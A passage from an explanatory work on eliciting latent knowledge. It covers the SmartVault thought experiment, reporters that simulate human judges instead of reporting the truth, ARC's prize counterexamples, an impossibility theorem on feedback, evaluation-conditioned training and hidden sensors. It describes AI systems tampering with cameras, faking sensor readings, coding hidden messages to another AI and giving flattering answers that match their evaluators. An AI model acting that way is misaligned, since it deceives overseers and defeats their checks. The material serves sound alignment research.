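The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, because people can't reliably label cases like the bottom row. Both reporters match every label, so the labels can't be used to select one over the other.

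If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help, because the owner is using one learned human model to check another. The simulator answers as a person would from the same images and actions, so covering the lens still scores highly and the search selects it again.

Mistakes in the labels break the tie in the simulator's favour. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and are fooled in five of them. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in those five, so training counts five errors against it. The simulator reproduces the mistakes, so it has no errors. With a million labels and the same error rate, the translator would have 500 errors and the simulator still none.

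Christiano and colleagues think developers could keep such errors rare. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, so that developers can remove doubtful cases from the data. Developers could also look for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, then discard them or relabel them more carefully.

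A training preference for the translator that doesn't depend on the labels would also help. Suppose the algorithm minimises the number of errors plus a penalty, which is 4 for the translator and 12 for the simulator. Training then selects the translator as long as the labels contain fewer than eight mistakes. Without such a penalty, the two tie even when the labels are perfect.

### What counts as a counterexample

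The report proceeds as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a reporter that gives bad answers, and the builder can reply that this world is inconsistent. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to establish three things:

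- **The model understands the question.** It would be enough, for example, if the model could predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that uses the same words.
- **Its answer is clearly wrong.** The question should concern something concrete, and the case should not be borderline. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is less clear what the right answer is.
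- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while reporting that the event did not happen.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge and relies on judgment to decide when a model has it. The report argues that this does little harm for now, because the counterexamples found so far are clear-cut. For example, the human simulator says that the diamond is on the pedestal, while the predictor's own calculation includes the picture over the lens.

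The conditions also don't require the reporter to explain ideas that people lack. If tiny machines in someone's brain influence which number they pick at random, the reporter can attribute the choice to chance. But if machines have replaced the part of the brain that remembers the capital of France, it would be clearly wrong to report that the person said "Paris" because they learned it at school.

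### Better labels and better-informed people

The human simulator fits the data because people who watched the vault produced the labels. The builder therefore proposes next to get labels from the person who planned the tampering. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer no longer gives the answer that matches the label.

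The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter finds flaw 9 and matches the operator's labels. It fails only when the vault exploits something no person knows about. For example, a stronger AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a property of transistors that human physics doesn't cover. Even the most thorough simulated person would then report that all is well.

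If ignorance is the problem, AI assistants could help people learn by running experiments, explaining the results and pointing out overlooked possibilities. Researchers have suggested ways to keep such assistants honest, including having AIs debate in front of a human judge and breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work.

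Their counterexample is that teaching people what the predictor has learned, in steps people can follow, might take far more computation than training the predictor. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, can find the predictor without anyone understanding the result. Their example compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. They want a method that adds little to the computation the predictor needs, because they expect strong incentives to build systems like the SmartVault even if the safe version requires too much. When computation is limited, the assistants stop before people know everything the predictor represents. A reporter can then simulate the best-informed person possible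 within that limit.

The builder's third proposal would use a method called imitative generalisation to let people adopt the best predictive model. An algorithm searches over possible changes to people's understanding of the world and picks the one that most improves their predictions of the video. People would get the fact about transistors from the new model, without having to discover it themselves, and could use it to label cases of tampering they couldn't see before.

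But the best model for predicting images might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Someone could use it to predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the model and the person divide the world into different things. They compare it to aliens giving us the program they use to simulate our universe. After perhaps a few years of studying the program as it ran, people might recognise themselves in it and feel sure that they had matched its parts to the familiar world correctly. But nobody has described how to verify the match for every model we might receive. If an algorithm searches for any match that reproduces human answers, it can find the human simulator again.

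### Penalties on how the reporter works

All these proposals change the labels, and the breaker can counter each with a better-informed simulator. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training must also consider how the reporter computes its answers. A *regularizer* does this by penalizing some property of the reporter, as in the example with penalties of 4 and 12. It is hard to find a property that the simulator always has more of.

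Size does not reliably distinguish the simulator from the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions can be long. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In its example, the inhabitants of such a world can see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they talk about large objects that move across the grid. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which the inhabitants expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly, so with large enough objects the simulator is the smaller program.

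Favoring the faster reporter might work better. Even for a simple question, the simulator has to run inference in a model of the human, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the lookup could take longer than simulating the human's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones, because someone might design questions that take longer to answer by simulating a person than by looking up the facts.

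Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predicted images come last, and the simulator depends on them, so training could penalise reporters that answer only at the end. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so a reporter penalised for answering late will output "safe".

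A translator also depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces images. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that give plausible answers with many different predictors. A simulator can avoid the penalty by first checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they aren't the expected ones.

The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there looks suspicious. A bad reporter would then need consistent answers across many possible cases, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is usually a way to appear consistent with little computation, but describe their argument as far from watertight.

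### The prize contest and the reporter that randomises

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a test case that combines all the difficulties found so far. The predictor can be arbitrarily larger than the human's model and yet have a shorter description, as when simple physical laws govern an enormous number of atoms. After the tampering, there may be no further action that reveals anything is wrong. Undetectable tampering can't share its early steps with detectable tampering, so people can't learn to recognise it from failed attempts.

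A proposal could win a prize by forcing the breaker to think of something new. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals. The organisation awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. It also described counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

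One family of regularizers rewards reporters whose answers vary. When a real diamond and a picture of one produce the same images, the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator distinguishes them. But a reporter can vary its answers without tracking whether the diamond is there. Suppose people who see a certain image think there is a 10% chance that it hides a theft, but 50 of 100 predicted futures with that image really involve one. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "stolen" in about 10 of the 100. Its answers then vary with the internal state, which the regularizer rewards, and also match people's estimate of the risk. But only about five of those 10 answers are correct, and the reporter misses the other 45 thefts.

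Random answers would be of little use, so another family of proposals rewards *reporters that help a second AI*, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The breaker replies that the reporter could send the second AI a code through the wording of its answers, or through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The builder can restrict the reporter to short, consistent answers to relevant questions. But where tampering is possible, the images don't settle many relevant facts, and the reporter can still encode messages in its answers about them. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to the versions with these restrictions because breaking them requires an additional pessimistic assumption.

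The other prize-winning regularizers and their counterexamples were as follows.

| What the regularizer asks for | Why it should favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers when the predictor's state changes only a little | If a thief puts up a screen faster each time, the simulator abruptly switches to "safe" once the screen goes up between two camera frames | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the state and a large change to the world |
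| Reading few of the predictor's internal values | The translator needs only the values that concern the diamond | In some cases, fewer values settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Working from a compressed state that answers questions but can't recreate the images | The simulator needs the images | The program that compresses the state can simulate the person first and store only the person's conclusions |
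| Sensible answers after someone alters the predictor's state and reruns it | The translator's other answers change as the real facts would | The reporter can detect the alteration and simulate a person who is imagining the altered situation |
| Small changes to the reporter as developers move to stronger predictors | Translation is easy for a simple predictor, and small updates should preserve it | A stronger predictor may acquire a new way of predicting, and adding a simulator for it can be easier than adding another translator |

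Some of these counterexamples are much less certain than the simple case of two reporters that fit the same labels. For instance, the Alignment Research Center is unsure whether any program could compute the compressed state efficiently enough. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

### How much a possible failure should count

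The builder loses a round as soon as the breaker describes one plausible world in which the training fails, however unlikely that world is. According to the contest rules, such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Paul Christiano had already defended this approach in *My research methodology* (2021), using an earlier version of the camera story. He thinks an AI will probably tamper with its cameras this way eventually, but calls it far from certain.

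He studies the worst case mainly because the facts about future networks are unknown, while an idea can be tested quickly against an imagined failure. A method that survived every such test would have a good chance of working whatever those facts turned out to be. According to the 2021 report, a method that works on today's systems might break down soon after AI surpasses people, possibly without much warning.

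The breaker's stories also have to withstand scrutiny. Christiano once objected to imitative generalisation by imagining a predictor that simulates the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the simulated world. He replaced the atoms with a coarser but still unfamiliar description, and the problem for imitative generalisation remained. Some critics say that real networks are much messier than these examples. He replies that he doubts a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on messy reasoning.

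Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes cases where something is optimising against you from cases where you are drawing from a set that contains some bad options. If an AI is searching for plans that get past its overseers, the rarity of such plans is no reassurance. Gradient descent isn't optimising against developers, so the risk depends on how common bad models are rather than on whether any exist. If half of the models it might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

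The SmartVault contains both situations. The system searches for the plan that scores highest. Suppose a reporter catches 999 of every 1,000 fakes. If the search considers 100,000 fakes, about 100 get past the reporter, and the search will select one of them if it scores higher than the best honest plan. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, and it makes sense to hold the reporter's answers to something close to a worst-case standard.

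Training the reporter is different, because gradient descent doesn't select it for fooling the owner. The breaker has shown that a human simulator can fit the data and can sometimes be smaller or faster than the direct translator. This refutes any claim that training will always produce the translator, but counterexamples can't show how often training would produce the simulator. To find out, someone would have to train reporters and see which kind emerges.

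Shlegeris also defends making pessimistic assumptions even when they are unlikely to be true. Cryptographers designed codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe without it. Similarly, a reporter that stayed truthful for every possible predictor would stay truthful for the real one. The comparison is weaker if no such reporter exists, because researchers could then reject methods that would have worked on the systems people build. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

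If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, without a complete solution, they would train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases has probably learned to imitate people, so it will tend to miss the tampering that people miss. An alarm that no person would have raised is more likely to come from what the predictor represents. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other, since a reporter could then do either at random.

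If each of ten reporters had an independent 50% chance of being a direct translator, the probability that at least one was a direct translator would be about 99.9%. But they would all learn from human labels through similar algorithms, so if the simulator is easier to learn, all ten could be simulators.

In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the overall picture. Friedl and colleagues have since proved an impossibility result about what feedback can guarantee. The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its internal structure, without relying on samples of its outputs. It still hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as the image of the missing diamond does. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's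 Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that this part of the work is mostly on hold.

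## Whether correct feedback can guarantee honest reports

In the SmartVault story, correct labels fit both the direct translator and the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues argued from imagined cases, whereas Friedl and colleagues define the problem with causal influence diagrams and prove what feedback can and can't guarantee.

### The missing arrow

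In their weather-reporter diagram, the readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed are *observable*, meaning that the developers have access to their values, while sunshine is latent. The diagram contains these paths:

sunshine → readings → answer → reward

readings → reward

No arrow runs directly from sunshine to the reward, so the developers can give the agent a point when its reported rainfall matches the rain gauge, but not when its report of sunshine matches the sky. The agent may be able to infer from a warm, dry reading that the sun is shining, but it earns the same reward on any two days with the same readings and the same answer, even if the sky was different.

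The wind and the gauge's reading are also separate variables, though having a gauge makes wind seem easier. Suppose the gauge jams at 5 km/h during a storm, and the agent can tell from the other instruments that the wind is nearer 60. The right answer is then 5 to "What does the gauge read?" and about 60 to "How strong is the wind?" While the gauge works, both questions have the same answer, so an agent that developers ask about the wind may learn to report the gauge's reading. Once the gauge jams, developers who check answers against it will reward the agent for saying 5. If the agent had caused the jam, this would be observation tampering.

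### Truthful answers and honest answers

The environment can take different forms, such as one where the gauge works and one where it jams. Friedl and colleagues call these forms distributions, and they define an *agent* as a rule that supplies a policy for each one. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy for each one earns the highest possible average reward there.

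A *training strategy* has three parts:

- a training reward, which can depend only on observable variables;
- a procedure for collecting data, which chooses distributions and policies to try from those available in training;
- an algorithm that takes an initial agent and the data and returns a trained agent.

An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if y is the value the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

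Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every other value y′

These probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but untruthful. Another referee overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes. He is also honest, but his call is wrong because his model is inaccurate.

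A training strategy solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about facts that are latent for the developers. The definition covers only the agent's best guess. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is safe can honestly answer "safe", although its owner would probably want to know about the 40% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because today's language models mostly make assertions rather than report probabilities.

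They also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch, where the predictor may have no variable for "diamond".

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If it gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, it expects to earn 0.6 points on average for answering "sunshine" and 0.2 for either alternative. The answer with the highest expected reward is always the one the agent considers most probable, which is the definition of an honest answer. This holds even when the agent's beliefs are mistaken. Similarly, if an infallible video review checks every call after the match and the referee earns a point for each correct one, the suspicious referee expects to score highest by calling what he believes.

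For a capable agent with enough information, honest answers are also true. Friedl and colleagues prove this for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on the state of the world, so that an agent can't do well without learning about it, and the agent's observations must settle the answer. A perfect model then gives the true value a probability of 1. The closer an agent comes to the best possible reward across different versions of the environment, the smaller the errors in its own probabilities must be. Once those errors are below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

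This result assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing else that in turn affects the reward. A reporter that only answers questions can meet that condition, but an agent that can reach the gauge can't, because its decision can change the reading, which affects the reward. Suppose the agent has to predict tomorrow's wind and is 60% sure of its best guess. An honest prediction earns 0.6 points on average, but jamming the gauge and predicting the jammed reading earns a full point, so correct feedback rewards honesty only if the agent can't tamper with the gauge.

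### Mistakes the agent can predict

Developers can rarely review answers without error, so Friedl and colleagues add an *evaluator* to the diagram. The evaluator forms its own best guess and gives the agent 1 point when the agent's answer matches it. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is one example, but the evaluator could also be a program or a learned human model.

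Random mistakes may do no harm. If a code reviewer misjudges 5% of programs and nothing about a program reveals which, the agent's best prediction of her verdict is still the truth. A *learnable mistake* is one where the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the fact. Suppose the reviewer passes 80% of programs with a certain hidden flaw. For such a program, answering "correct" earns 0.8 points on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2. If she passes only 40% of them, the honest answer, "incorrect", earns more, with 0.6 points against 0.4. But if the agent notices that she misses the flaw only in long programs, it can tell the 40% she passes from the rest, and the mistakes become learnable.

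If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then under the same conditions as before, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This follows directly because the agent knows when the evaluator is wrong, but gets the highest reward for giving the answer it doesn't believe.

The result depends on "robustly capable" meaning exactly optimal. If people mislabel five of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, an honest agent still earns 99.95% of the maximum. That agent is not robustly capable under this definition, but training that stops slightly short of the optimum could still produce it.

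### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem concerns an evaluator that is never wrong on S, the set of training distributions, but is wrong on at least one distribution outside it. Suppose the training reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S. Then the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

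The proof compares two reward rules:

U = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given the agent's information, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise

1. On every distribution in S, the evaluator is right, so the two rules pay for the same answers and have the same optimal policies.
2. Take an agent that maximises Ũ everywhere, inside S and outside it. On S its policies are also optimal under U, so it is robustly capable there by either rule.
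3. On some distribution outside S, the evaluator's best guess is wrong. The agent gives that guess, which earns 1 under Ũ and 0 under U.
4. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents on S may output this one.

In the weather example, S could contain only days when the gauge works. An agent that reports the wind and an agent that reports the evaluator's reading of the gauge would both get full marks on all of them. Adding more such days would not distinguish the two agents. On the day the gauge jams, one reports 60 and the other 5. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example with code, in which an engineer correctly labels ordinary programs but would miss subtle failures in adversarial ones. An agent trained on her labels may have learned to predict either whether code works or whether she would think it works.

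This argument needs only one possible agent that maximises Ũ, and such an agent exists whether or not it can touch the gauge. So, unlike the positive results, the argument doesn't require that the agent's answer affect only its reward.

### What the theorem leaves open

The paper calls a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. Once the proof has shown that the simulator is robustly capable on S, the conclusion follows almost directly from this definition, so the theorem is as much about what the developers don't know as about the limits of feedback.

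Friedl and colleagues summarise the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy can give certainty if it depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a strategy whose reward depends only on behaviour isn't necessarily indifferent, because gradient descent may reach one network much more easily than another that gives the same answers in training. A proof that gradient descent always reached the honest network would show that the strategy isn't indifferent, but nobody has proved this for realistic networks.

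The theorem also doesn't give the probability that a strategy will produce an honest agent. It is consistent with a strategy that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 and with one that never succeeds.

A developer can drop the assumption of indifference by penalising complexity or computation, as Christiano and colleagues considered, or by inspecting the agent's internals. This removes the theorem's obstacle but doesn't guarantee honest reports. In the Alignment Research Center's prize contest, some entrants proposed looking for a model of human judgment inside the reporter. For instance, developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if this worked well. The counterexample was a human simulator with scrambled internals that were hard to adapt to any other task. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating,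 the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the translator. The penalty would also tend to favour scrambled simulators, since scrambling lets them avoid it.

There is some empirical evidence on how often training finds something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't judge. One of them closely resembles the theorem's setting. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of school maths problems, hoping it had learned to detect truth in general. Other methods used no labels and looked for statements that the model's internal activity separated into consistent opposites.

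The researchers made the test harder by adding a feature unrelated to correctness. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Performance fell most for the features that were most salient to the model. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. Combining the label-free methods with correct labels on easy cases helped only partly, and no technique worked reliably.

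These results come from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, on data chosen to expose the weakness. They show that correct labels on easy cases, even together with access to the model's internals, can lead to a detector of something other than truth. They don't show that training usually produces an evaluation simulator, since a probe that responds to punctuation isn't simulating an evaluator.

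### Describing a better judge than the one in training

If developers can't provide a perfect judge during training, they could try describing one to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of how its feedback works. The feedback varies in quality, and the labels reflect that. When people use the model, the label describes a stricter evaluator than any in training. The researchers hope the model will have learned to do whatever the described evaluator would reward.

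The post *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* gives two premises for its method: describing feedback accurately is easier than giving feedback that reliably produces the intended behaviour, and capable models already know enough to behave well under a better evaluator. The first premise is fairly plausible for evidence, because "The judge watched one camera for ten minutes" can be an accurate label even if nobody knows all the ways to fool that camera.

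Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,300 slanted responses to political prompts, written from four editorial perspectives ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The training labels named the perspective. In testing, the label described an unbiased evaluator, which was absent from training. They mainly measured how often the model treated a pair of opposing political prompts consistently.

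In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The evaluator had a suggestibility score s, which set the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. In testing, the label was 0%.

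Each experiment had two control models, one trained without labels and one trained with shuffled labels that didn't match the feedback. The second control was included to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

| Result | No label | Shuffled label | Correct label | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts treated even-handedly | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
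| Wrong sums approved, as a share of all responses | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Half of the users' sums were wrong, so a rate of 47.9% means that the model approved nearly all the wrong ones. With correct labels, it approved about 43% of the wrong ones on average across nine training runs. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. According to the post, which reports earlier versions of both experiments, the arithmetic result depended heavily on tuning, and even putting the label in bold type helped. In that version, sycophancy rose slightly as the label approached 0%, possibly because the label was too far from anything in training.

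The political result is harder to interpret. The untrained model was the most even-handed, although it also refused more often. A commenter on the post suggested that the method only recovers an ability that the slanted training had damaged. The researchers agreed that this was technically true, and said they had in mind developers with no unbiased articles to train on. Because the grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

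### Whether the labels avoid the theorem

In the arithmetic experiment, a program calculated the reward from the correct sum, so the training process always had access to the truth. In half of the training examples, s was below 1, and correcting a wrong answer earned more than approving it. To follow the test label, the model therefore had to extend a tendency that training had already rewarded.

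The control without labels had a weaker incentive to be honest than it may seem, because approving a wrong sum earned 1 point on average over all values of s, the same as correcting it. With labels, the model could average 1.125 points by correcting wrong sums for strict evaluators and approving them for suggestible ones. Training with labels therefore rewarded the model for distinguishing evaluators. In the tests, models trained with correct labels did so, approving more wrong sums as the label described a more permissive evaluator.

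This lets the method tolerate learnable mistakes. Harris and colleagues deliberately reward wrong answers in some training examples, so the best policy in training includes flattery. They accept this because the model learns to connect flattery with a particular kind of evaluator, which they can leave out of the description when the model is in use. A model trained this way might also exploit a weak evaluator more skilfully, as the same commenter objected.

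The impossibility theorem still applies if training doesn't favor one reporter over another that fits the training data equally well. Suppose developers train the SmartVault's reporter with labels that describe judges who have one, two or three cameras, and then use it with the label "a judge who sees everything". One reporter tells the truth under that label. Another takes the label to mean the best judge described in training, and answers as someone with three cameras would. The two give the same answers on every training example. If a thief then fools all three cameras, the first reports the theft, while the second reports that the diamond is safe.

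Harris and colleagues consider the objection that a model may discount a label that describes implausibly good evaluation. They reply that the model is likely to treat the label as true to some extent, because even a little information about an uncertain feature of the evaluation would be useful, but they remain unsure and think the problem needs more study. They claim only that labels can improve on ordinary training, which the theorem allows. Their experiments can't settle how a model would treat a label about hidden facts, because in the arithmetic task the reward depended on the true sum, and in the political task the untrained model could already give even-handed answers when asked.

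## Hidden sensors and judges that gather their own evidence

Developers can easily describe a better judge to a model, but the model may not act as if that judge were real. They can instead improve the real judge's evidence, most simply by adding sensors.

Extra sensors can make faking harder. In the room-cleaning example, the agent loses 4 points by cleaning and 2 by staging a photograph. If three sensors each needed a separate fake, the agent would lose 6 points by faking and would do better to clean. But if all three sensors are cameras, one staged room can fool them all, and the agent still loses only 2 points. An extra sensor therefore makes faking harder only if the fakes for the other sensors don't fool it too.

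Extra sensors can also catch more fakes, but again only if they fail separately. Suppose each sensor on its own catches 10% of fakes. Attempting a fake takes 2 points from the agent's score however many sensors there are, and the agent loses the 10-point prize if any sensor raises an alarm. If the sensors are independent, a fake gets past all n of them with probability 0.9ⁿ.

Now suppose all the readings pass through one network hub. In 85% of attempts, the agent controls the hub and every sensor accepts the fake. In the other 15%, each sensor independently accepts it with probability 1/3. Each sensor still catches 10% of fakes, because 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.9. But a fake now gets past all n sensors with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × (1/3)ⁿ.

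| Sensors | Fake passes, independent sensors | Net from faking | Fake passes, shared hub | Net from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.0 | 90% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 73% | 5.3 | 86% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.5 | 85% | 6.5 |

Cleaning nets 6 points, so it is the better plan when there are three independent sensors, but not when the sensors are behind the shared hub, however many there are. A developer who tested the sensors one at a time would find the same 10% detection rate in both cases, so the tests have to include fakes aimed at several sensors at once.

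Sensors are more likely to fail separately if they measure different things and send their readings by different routes. For example, a picture placed over the SmartVault's camera does not affect a scale under the pedestal.

### Sensors that don't count towards the score

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes adding sensors whose readings never enter the score that guides the SmartVault's search. The predictor learns to predict every sensor, but the search chooses

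the plan a that maximises the average of u(readings of the known sensors after a)

where u is the score. Before the vault acts, the owner compares the predicted readings of the known and hidden sensors. If a known camera is going to show a diamond while a hidden one shows an empty pedestal, the owner rejects the plan. The owner doesn't need a reporter that answers questions truthfully, only a predictor that is right about the readings.

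Suppose a picture over the known lens earns an average score of 9.9. Adding a second picture over the hidden lens leaves the score at 9.9, so the search does not favor that plan. If the second picture uses time or material that would have made the first one more reliable, the score might fall to 9.8, and the search would select the plan that covers only the known lens. In a causal influence diagram, no arrow runs from the hidden readings to the score.

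A plan can still fool a hidden sensor by accident. One commenter on the post points out that a screen some distance from two neighbouring cameras blocks the view of both. Another adds that the problem gets worse as the number of known sensors grows. With one known camera, the easiest fake may be a picture over its lens. With fifty known cameras and two hidden ones, the easiest may be a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal, which fools all 52. The second commenter therefore recommends hiding a whole type of sensor, so that fooling the known sensors does not also fool the hidden ones.

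The check also becomes less useful each time it exposes a fake. If developers keep adjusting the system until it passes, they select for systems that get past the hidden sensors, honest or not. Even if they start over after each failure, the failures suggest that faking is common.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose developers think their general approach is equally likely to be good or bad:

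| | Fakes only the known sensors | Fakes all sensors | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems from a good approach | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Systems from a bad approach | 80% | 15% | 5% |

A system that passes the check has about an 85% chance of being honest if it is the first one tested, 51% if one system failed before it, and 30% if two did. The post agrees that the method is a way to find out that a system has failed, and that developers can use it about once. One commenter thinks a few more uses are reasonable if developers try a very different approach after each failure.

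### A reporter that guesses the hidden readings

Developers could also use hidden sensors to train a reporter. People would see the extra readings before labelling its answers, so they would label correctly some cases where the known camera alone would have fooled them. But Christiano argues in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that the reporter could learn to predict the readings of every sensor, including the hidden ones, and answer as a person who had seen them all would. It would then be a better-informed human simulator, and would still be wrong whenever a fake fooled every sensor.

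The reporter might need little extra computation for this. It could detect the sensors in the building or infer their positions from the designers' past actions. It can predict what a sensor would show and simulate a person looking at the result, even without being certain that the sensor exists.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* concedes the point about training, calling it "pretty hopeless" to get an honest reporter from hidden data. Its method avoids the problem by only comparing readings. Even when Christiano's counterexample holds, the extra sensors can make faking harder, because the reporter can easily guess a reading, while the vault has to produce a plan that really fools the sensor. If the reporter predicts that there is a scale under the pedestal, covering the lens with a picture no longer gets a high score, and the search has to find a plan that also fakes the weight. If the vault can't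 locate the sensors, it may have to fake readings in many places.

Another reply is to train the system only on data from before anyone installed the hidden sensors, and to leave the designers' plans out of that data. The system then can't learn the sensors' positions from its training data. But a system that has learned a lot about people will still know that they use microphones and scales, and it can plan for the sensors they are likely to have hidden. Removing that knowledge could make the system worse at its job.

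Christiano also considers *hypothetical sensors*. Developers would install sensors of random types in random places and train a model to predict a reading from a description of the sensor. They could then use the model to predict readings for thousands of sensors that nobody had built. But the training descriptions all belonged to real sensors. If the model can distinguish hypothetical sensors from real ones, it may predict what someone would have entered in the dataset, which may differ from what the sensor would have shown. And if the vault looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, the correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor may be a tampered reading.

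### Experiments after the event

The owner could investigate afterwards instead of trying to install every useful sensor in advance. For example, an AI could help her build an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. This fails if the vault has also corrupted the equipment that carries out the experiment or the instruments that record it.

If people relied on the same instruments as the vault, it would have less reason to damage them, but it may have built other tools by then. It could also make a video look innocent to people while hiding the information it needs in the fine detail.

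An experiment meant to reveal a problem can also create it. If the owner asks an AI for actions that will produce suspicious readings, the AI can produce them by tampering with a working sensor. She might try to allow for this by treating a room as suspicious only if a short sequence of actions is enough to produce such readings.

In Christiano's example, a fake that takes 10N + 100 steps to build takes N steps to undo. If a fake took 2,100 steps to build, undoing it takes 200. In an untouched room, the AI could build a small fake in 110 steps and expose it in one more, 111 in total. By the owner's test, the untouched room would look more suspicious than the one with the elaborate fake.

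### When a thief does the faking

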